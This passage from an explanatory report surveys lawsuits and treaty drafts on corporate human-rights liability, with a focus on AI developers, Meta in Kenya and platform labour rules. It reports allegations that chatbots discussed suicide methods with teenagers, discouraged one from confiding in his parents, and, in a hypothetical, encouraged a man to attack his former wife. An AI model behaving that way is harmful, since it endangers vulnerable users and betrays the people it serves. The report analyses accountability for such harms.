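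The claimants still lost. They wanted a 45 percent emissions cut by 2030 from 2019 levels, but the Hague Court of Appeal found that it could not set that or any other percentage. Their lawyer, Roger Cox, told the Dutch Supreme Court on May 22, 2026 that the appeal judges had used a broad standard to find the duty but considered only scientific consensus when deciding what it required, according to Milieudefensie (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts an adviser's opinion to the Supreme Court by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of that year.

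A claim about dangerous AI capabilities would probably meet the same difficulty. A Dutch judge might well accept that a developer must reduce a grave risk that it creates and can control. But if the claimants asked the judge to set a maximum failure rate for the model's safeguards, the judge would find far less scientific agreement than there is on emissions.

### Meta in the Kenyan High Court

On November 3, 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, a group of men followed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, home from his university and shot him dead. Facebook posts over the previous three weeks had identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the rebels. In December 2022, his son Abrham sued Meta in Nairobi, together with the Ethiopian researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. The moderators for the region had worked in Nairobi for a contractor.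 The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's algorithms promoted posts inciting violence and that Meta was slow to remove them.

The claim rests on Kenya's constitution, whose Bill of Rights binds private persons as well as the state. The petitioners can therefore accuse Meta directly of violating rights such as life, dignity and equality. According to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025), they want an apology and changes to the algorithm. They also want a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion.

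In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to dismiss the case. It argued that this was a contract dispute that, under Facebook's terms of service, belonged in US courts, and that it had no employees in Kenya. The petitioners replied that their complaint was about what other users had posted and about violations that the terms do not cover. Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to dismiss the case. He held that the court could consider decisions by moderators in Kenya that may have affected human rights elsewhere. He also asked the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to decide, among other things, how far platforms are accountable when their use of AI violates rights.

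The ruling means only that the case meets the low threshold of not being hopeless. Meta sought permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025). The case had still not gone to trial and was due back in the High Court on November 12, 2026. Gathimba argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) that the Kenyan government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

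Kenya's employment court may be more useful to data labellers. In a case brought by 183 moderators dismissed by Meta's contractor, a judge called Meta their "true employer" (Nothias 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). The Court of Appeal let the case go ahead in September 2024.

### Suits by the families of chatbot users

The best-known cases against AI developers over deaths do not rely on human rights law. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive practices. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the design claims and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was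 protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven similar suits against the company followed in November.

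Both companies changed their products while these suits were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. Legislators and the Federal Trade Commission were also pressing the companies by then, so the suits were not the only cause. Still, Garcia settled about 15 months after filing, whereas the Falun Gong plaintiffs spent 15 years in court without a trial.

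### What human rights law would have added

Human rights treaties add very little to the claims of Garcia and the Raines. The United States has not ratified the children's convention, and its courts cannot enforce the ICCPR directly. Ordinary law already gave parents a claim for a child's death. The UN Guiding Principles might have helped slightly, as evidence of what a careful company checks before releasing a product to teenagers.

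| Case | Basis of the claim | Role of human rights law | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cisco* (US) | Alien Tort Statute and torture statute | The whole claim | Dismissed without trial |
| *Nevsun* (Canada) | Customary international law and ordinary torts | A main part of the claim | Allowed to proceed, then settled |
| *Vedanta* (UK) | Negligence | None needed | Allowed to proceed, then settled |
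| *Shell* (Netherlands) | Unwritten duty of care | Helps define the duty | Duty found, no order; appeal pending |
| *Meta* (Kenya) | Constitution | Binds the company directly | Allowed to proceed, no trial yet |
| *Garcia* (US) | Product liability and negligence | None | Mostly allowed to proceed, then settled |

None of these cases has ended with a court ordering a company to compensate someone for a human rights violation. Claimants received money when the company chose to settle after a judge had let the case proceed.

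Human rights law is more useful to people whose injuries ordinary law handles badly. Product liability generally requires physical injury or damage to property, so it does not help a job applicant whom a biased model rejects, though employment law may. The Kenyan petitioners also accuse Meta of discrimination because it allegedly protects users in Africa less well than users elsewhere. Many AI products work worse in African languages, but a negligence suit has no obvious place for a complaint of this kind. A constitutional claim also let the Katiba Institute sue on the public's behalf.

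The ICCPR could also weaken a developer's free speech defence. Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The ICCPR protects expression too, but it allows restrictions that are set by law and necessary to protect the rights of others. A court that starts from the ICCPR would probably find it easier to require safeguards for children.

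### Obstacles that remain

A claimant first has to get the developer into court. The Kenyan judges could find no address for Meta in the country, so in April 2023, four months after the petition, they allowed the petitioners to serve the papers in California. After Brexit, English judges regained the power to send claims against British companies to a foreign court, which they lacked under EU law when the Zambian villagers sued. They don't always use it, and in December 2024 the Court of Appeal let migrant workers from a Malaysian factory sue Dyson in England.

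Proving causation is difficult whenever another person acts between the company and the harm. Gunmen killed Meareg Amare, and Meta can argue that they might have found him without Facebook. His son will have to show what the recommendation system did with the posts and whether removing them earlier would have saved him. Garcia and the Raines had a more direct case because a chatbot was talking to their sons, but a defendant can still point to other causes of a suicide.

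The Raines found the conversations on their son's phone, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable evidence, and the most revealing evidence about how a company designed a system is usually inside the company. The suit against Cisco drew on a presentation that leaked in 2008, and *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes others that the Associated Press obtained. The Kenyan petitioners can use the Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Claimants without leaked documents have one underused option, a federal statute that lets American judges order a company to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. A claimant in Nairobi or Winnipeg could ask a court in California for a developer's test results, though the judge can refuse.

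The UK Supreme Court let the Zambian villagers sue in England mainly because they could not afford to sue in Zambia. It thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but found a real risk that they would not get justice there. They were very poor, had no legal aid, and could not lawfully agree to pay their lawyers only if they won. Few Zambian firms could have handled such a large case anyway. Campaign groups with donors can fund a case more easily, and losing need not ruin them. Milieudefensie had to pay only about €12,000 in costs after the Shell appeal, according to Douvartzidis's *The indirect horizontal effect of human rights*.

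Claimants who win in their own country may still have to collect the money in another. If the Kenyan court awarded $1.6 billion, the petitioners could pursue any money that Kenyan advertisers owe Meta, but would probably have to ask an American court for the rest. California's statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money but not orders to change an algorithm, and judges can refuse to enforce a judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction.

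The teacher in Winnipeg faces a further problem because her claim is for defamation. A 2010 federal law bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. In 2013 an appeals court relied on this law to stop the owners of a Nova Scotia lodge from collecting damages they had won in Canada against a blogger in Mississippi. If the developer has no assets in Canada, the teacher might do better to sue in California from the start.

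## The draft UN treaty on business and the ILO platform work convention

A treaty could remove several of the obstacles that defeat victims in national courts. Governments have been negotiating one since June 2014, when UN Human Rights Council resolution 26/9, drafted by Ecuador and South Africa, set up a working group to write a binding treaty on "transnational corporations and other business enterprises". In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, finished a narrower treaty on work through digital platforms.

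The draft business treaty would bind states, which would then have to bind companies. Its main articles set out what "States Parties shall" do, so a developer would have no new obligations until a state party passed a law imposing them.

### Which companies and which rights

The latest full text is the UN Human Rights Council's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2023). In October 2025 the chair of the talks, Ecuadorian ambassador Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, suggested new wording for parts of Articles 4 to 11. *Linda Wood Reporting From the Eleventh session* (2025), on legal scholar Larry Catá Backer's blog, reprints the paper containing these suggestions. They have no legal status, but they show where the chair thinks states could agree.

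Article 3 of the draft covers all business activities. A footnote to the 2014 resolution left out purely local companies, and according to ESCR-Net (2026), a network of human rights groups, states still disagree about which companies to include. This disagreement matters little for the largest AI developers, because a company with users in a hundred countries is transnational under any definition. It matters more for a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model and sells it only in its own country. France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) stressed the need for a broad scope in its *Opinion on the Updated Draft Business and Human Rights Treaty* (2023).

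The list of rights could make a larger difference. The chair suggests that each state make companies respect the human rights in the treaties it has ratified, customary international law, general principles of law and its own legislation. China could then join without having to make DeepSeek respect the ICCPR, and the United States could join without making OpenAI respect the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The UN Guiding Principles set a higher standard for companies but are not legally binding.

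### Prevention

Under Article 6, each state would have to regulate the activities of companies in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The chair proposes adding "whether those activities are carried out domestically or abroad". For states that joined, this would largely settle whether a home state must control what its companies do to people in other countries. Each state would also have to require human rights due diligence. The chair would extend this to the environment, so it would cover the environmental effects of a developer's data centres.

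The duty applies to business activities, not products on sale, so it should cover training and internal use. How well it covers them would depend on each country's law. The chair's paper treats it as a duty of conduct, like the duty to protect under existing treaties.

### Legal liability

Article 8 requires states to make companies liable for human rights abuses. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative. The chair's paper traces this wording to earlier treaties, including the protocol on the sale of children.

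The 2023 text covers conspiring in an abuse and "aiding, abetting, facilitating, and counselling" one. The chair proposes replacing these terms, which come mostly from criminal law, with causing and contributing. A company would contribute if its acts or omissions combined with someone else's to cause harm, or if it substantially influenced another person to cause it. If a chatbot encouraged a man for weeks to attack his former wife and nobody at the company knew, her lawyer would struggle to show that the developer "counselled" the attack. Under the new wording, the lawyer could argue that the developer's failure to fix the model substantially influenced the man.

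A proposed Article 8.6 bis would require states to provide for "joint and several liability", which lets a victim recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A company would share liability if it failed to take adequate measures against foreseeable abuses by someone with whom it had a business relationship. This would help the data labeller in Nairobi, because the developer can currently say that the contractor alone set her wages. The article would probably also cover abuses by a firm that builds on the model, but not those by an individual who chats with it.

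### Jurisdiction and applicable law

Under Article 9, a state's courts could hear a case if the abuse or the harm occurred at least partly there, or if the company was domiciled there. A Kenyan court could therefore hear a claim against a Californian developer over harm to a user in Nairobi. The draft's rules on access to information could also help the teacher in Winnipeg get the developer's records.

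The chair's most disputed addition, Article 9.4 bis, would create a "forum of necessity". A country's courts could hear a civil claim if the claimant could not reasonably be expected to sue elsewhere and the case had a sufficient connection to the country. The presence of the claimant or the company's assets there could be enough of a connection.

A government might use an American model to identify an activist from private messages and then torture her. Her home courts would not hear the case, and after the US Supreme Court's *Cisco* decision she could no longer sue the developer in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute. If she now lived in Berlin, Germany had joined the treaty, and no other court was realistically open to her, a German judge could hear her claim. The developer would reply that she could still bring an ordinary tort claim in California, and the judge would have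 to decide whether that was a realistic option.

Supporters see the rule as a last resort against a denial of justice. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a report by a network of Catholic development organisations, describes an "emerging consensus" in its favour. Business representatives object to the wider jurisdiction rules, which ESCR-Net defends as resting on "clear, accepted links". According to the chair's paper, some national systems may not permit such a rule, and looser jurisdiction rules in general could lead to parallel lawsuits and claimants shopping for a favourable court.

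The conditions in Article 9.4 bis address much of this objection, because the rule applies only where no other court is available. Quebec and the Netherlands already have comparable rules, and foreign claimants have not overwhelmed their courts. The word "presence" is the weak point, because a claimant could establish it simply by flying in. Requiring residence would make the rule easier to defend.

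Article 11 would let a victim ask for the claim to be governed by the law of another country, which could be where the acts occurred, where they had their effects, or where the company is domiciled. A Kenyan claimant could ask for Californian product liability law if it was more generous. The current wording leaves it unclear whether victims have a right to choose the law or only to request it. The chair would make the choice "subject to the legal principles" of the country hearing the case, which would give a reluctant judge a reason to refuse.

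### The monitoring committee and the idea of a court

The drafts provide for a committee of independent experts modelled on the existing UN treaty committees. It would review states' reports and issue general comments, but it could not give orders to a developer.

Some participants want an international court to judge transnational companies. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reports that the idea came up at the October 2026 session and is gaining ground in Geneva. Such a court would be the first mechanism of its kind able to rule against a developer directly. States seem unlikely to create one soon, since they still cannot agree on which companies the treaty covers.

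### Twelve years of talks

The working group published drafts in 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023. CIDSE counted 63 states at the eleventh session in October 2025, where delegates finished going through the 2023 text. According to ESCR-Net, the chair then said he wanted to conclude the treaty within two years.

The chair's timetable already looks unrealistic. ISHR's *Transnational corporations treaty must prioritise people and planet over corporate interests* reports that a preparatory meeting in 2025 was cancelled for lack of funds. The chair now plans a revised draft in 2027, as ESCR-Net reported in June. If he keeps to his deadline of autumn 2027, governments may have only one regular October session to negotiate the new text. Even a finished treaty would need ratifications, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

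The twelfth session opened on Monday, October 12, 2026, according to *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), a press release by the Austrian campaign group Südwind. Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN binding treaty* explains that in July the organisers moved the session a week earlier, which is why some websites still give later dates. Negotiators began with the 2023 draft, and the working group's report will normally go to the Human Rights Council early in 2027.

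### Who supports the treaty

The resolution passed in 2014 by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and South Korea voted against it, China voted for it and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Most of the voting states that are home to large AI developers therefore opposed the treaty from the beginning.

Ecuador still leads the talks. Colombia, Mexico, Palestine, Brazil and Uruguay have pushed for stronger text. Mexico also wants human rights to prevail over trade and investment agreements, which could matter for AI because some trade agreements limit when a government may demand access to source code.

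The European Union attends the negotiations and comments on most articles but has no formal mandate to negotiate. *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, from the Lisbon research centre NOVA BHRE, argues that the treaty matters more now that the EU has cut back its own due diligence law. The cuts do increase the need for a treaty, but they also make European agreement less likely, because the chair's proposals on liability and applicable law resemble rules that the EU has just deleted. Some member states also show little interest. Südwind says that Austria has not spoken once in eleven years of negotiations.

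The United States stayed out of the treaty negotiations for years, then joined in 2021 to argue for a looser framework based on the Guiding Principles. The Trump administration stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in 2025. China has participated in the negotiations throughout, but has resisted broad jurisdiction and asked for more deference to national law. It might accept a treaty that left cases against Chinese companies to Chinese courts, but such a treaty would do little for foreign users of DeepSeek.

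Business groups want states to delete or rewrite the main provisions and rely on voluntary standards. Campaign groups fear a weak compromise. In an October position paper, CIDSE asked negotiators to put substance before speed. A participant from FIAN International, which campaigns for the right to food, told ESCR-Net that Britain, Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia had made "defensive" contributions in May.

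Digital technology has had a small part in the negotiations. The 2021 draft counted activities "by electronic means" as business activities, and the chair's redraft includes an optional phrase protecting victims from intimidation "whether online or offline". Neither addresses training data or automated decisions. Campaigners seem to be paying more attention to the tech sector. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Beyond self-regulation* includes an event on whether a binding treaty can deliver accountability there, and Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* names Palantir alongside oil companies. General wording would probably serve people harmed by AI better than a special chapter on AI, which could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

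### The ILO convention on platform work

The ILO adopted its platform work convention in 2026, after a first round of negotiations in 2025. Governments, employers and unions all vote at the ILO's annual conference, so companies had a formal say in the text.

The ILO's drafts for the conference would require ratifying states to make platforms tell workers when an automated system monitors or evaluates their work or affects their access to it. Workers could request a written explanation of an automated decision, and human review of the most serious ones, such as account suspension. Delegates could amend the drafts, so a platform's exact duties depend on the adopted wording and on the national law that implements it.

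The drafts defined a platform broadly enough to include work done entirely online. Someone who labels images at home for a platform that assigns tasks and pays by software would therefore be a platform worker, whether or not the law calls her an employee. The labeller in Nairobi probably would not be, because she works for an ordinary contractor. The duties fall on the platform, so a developer would owe them directly if it ran its own labelling platform. If it only bought labelled data, it would be affected indirectly, through higher prices or new contract terms.

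ILO conventions normally need only two ratifications and take effect a year after the second. Even governments that voted against a new convention must bring it before their national legislature, or whichever body can act on it, within 12 to 18 months, though they do not have to ratify it.

### How unions can complain

An individual worker cannot complain to the ILO, but a union can file a "representation" that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. A committee with one representative each of governments, employers and workers examines the case and reports to the ILO's Governing Body, which can publish the representation and the government's reply. For graver cases, another state that has ratified the convention or a delegate to the annual conference can file a complaint, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. If the state ignores the commission, the Governing Body can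 recommend that the conference take action, which it has done only against Myanmar in 2000 and Belarus in 2023.

Unions can complain to the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association about violations of the right to organise and bargain in any member state, including the United States and China, even if the state has not ratified the relevant conventions. A union could do so if American law failed to protect data workers dismissed for organising. In 2007, after an American union complained, the committee asked the United States to promote collective bargaining for public employees in North Carolina, where state law still bans it.

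### Developers whose home states stay out

Suppose Kenya joins the business treaty and the United States does not. A Nairobi family sues an American developer over a chatbot that encouraged their son to kill himself. The Kenyan court has jurisdiction because the harm occurred in Kenya, and it awards damages. The treaty would add less at this stage than it seems, because Kenyan courts have already allowed a case against Meta to proceed under Kenya's constitution.

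If the developer refuses to pay, Kenya can seize whatever money the company has there, which may be very little, and the treaty would not bind an American court. Courts in countries that had joined the treaty might have to enforce the award, however. The chair's paper mentions strengthening the rules on recognising and enforcing foreign judgments, which earlier drafts contained. If Ireland joined and the final text obliged its courts to enforce the Kenyan award, the family could pursue the developer's assets in Dublin, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters. Ireland's ratification could therefore help the family more than ratification by a dozen countries where the company has only users.

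Even then, the treaty would mainly help people collect compensation after they had been harmed. A Kenyan court could order the developer to change its model, but that order would be much harder to enforce abroad than an award of damages. A home state that had not joined the treaty would still have no duty under it to supervise training.

The platform work convention gives less leverage to the states where workers live. A developer that wants French customers has to deal with French law, but it can buy labelled data from almost anywhere. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly cut off its workers in Kenya. If only a few countries ratify the convention, a platform that dislikes their rules can cut off workers there too. Ratification by the countries where developers are based would help only if those countries also held the developers responsible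 for how foreign platforms treat data labellers.
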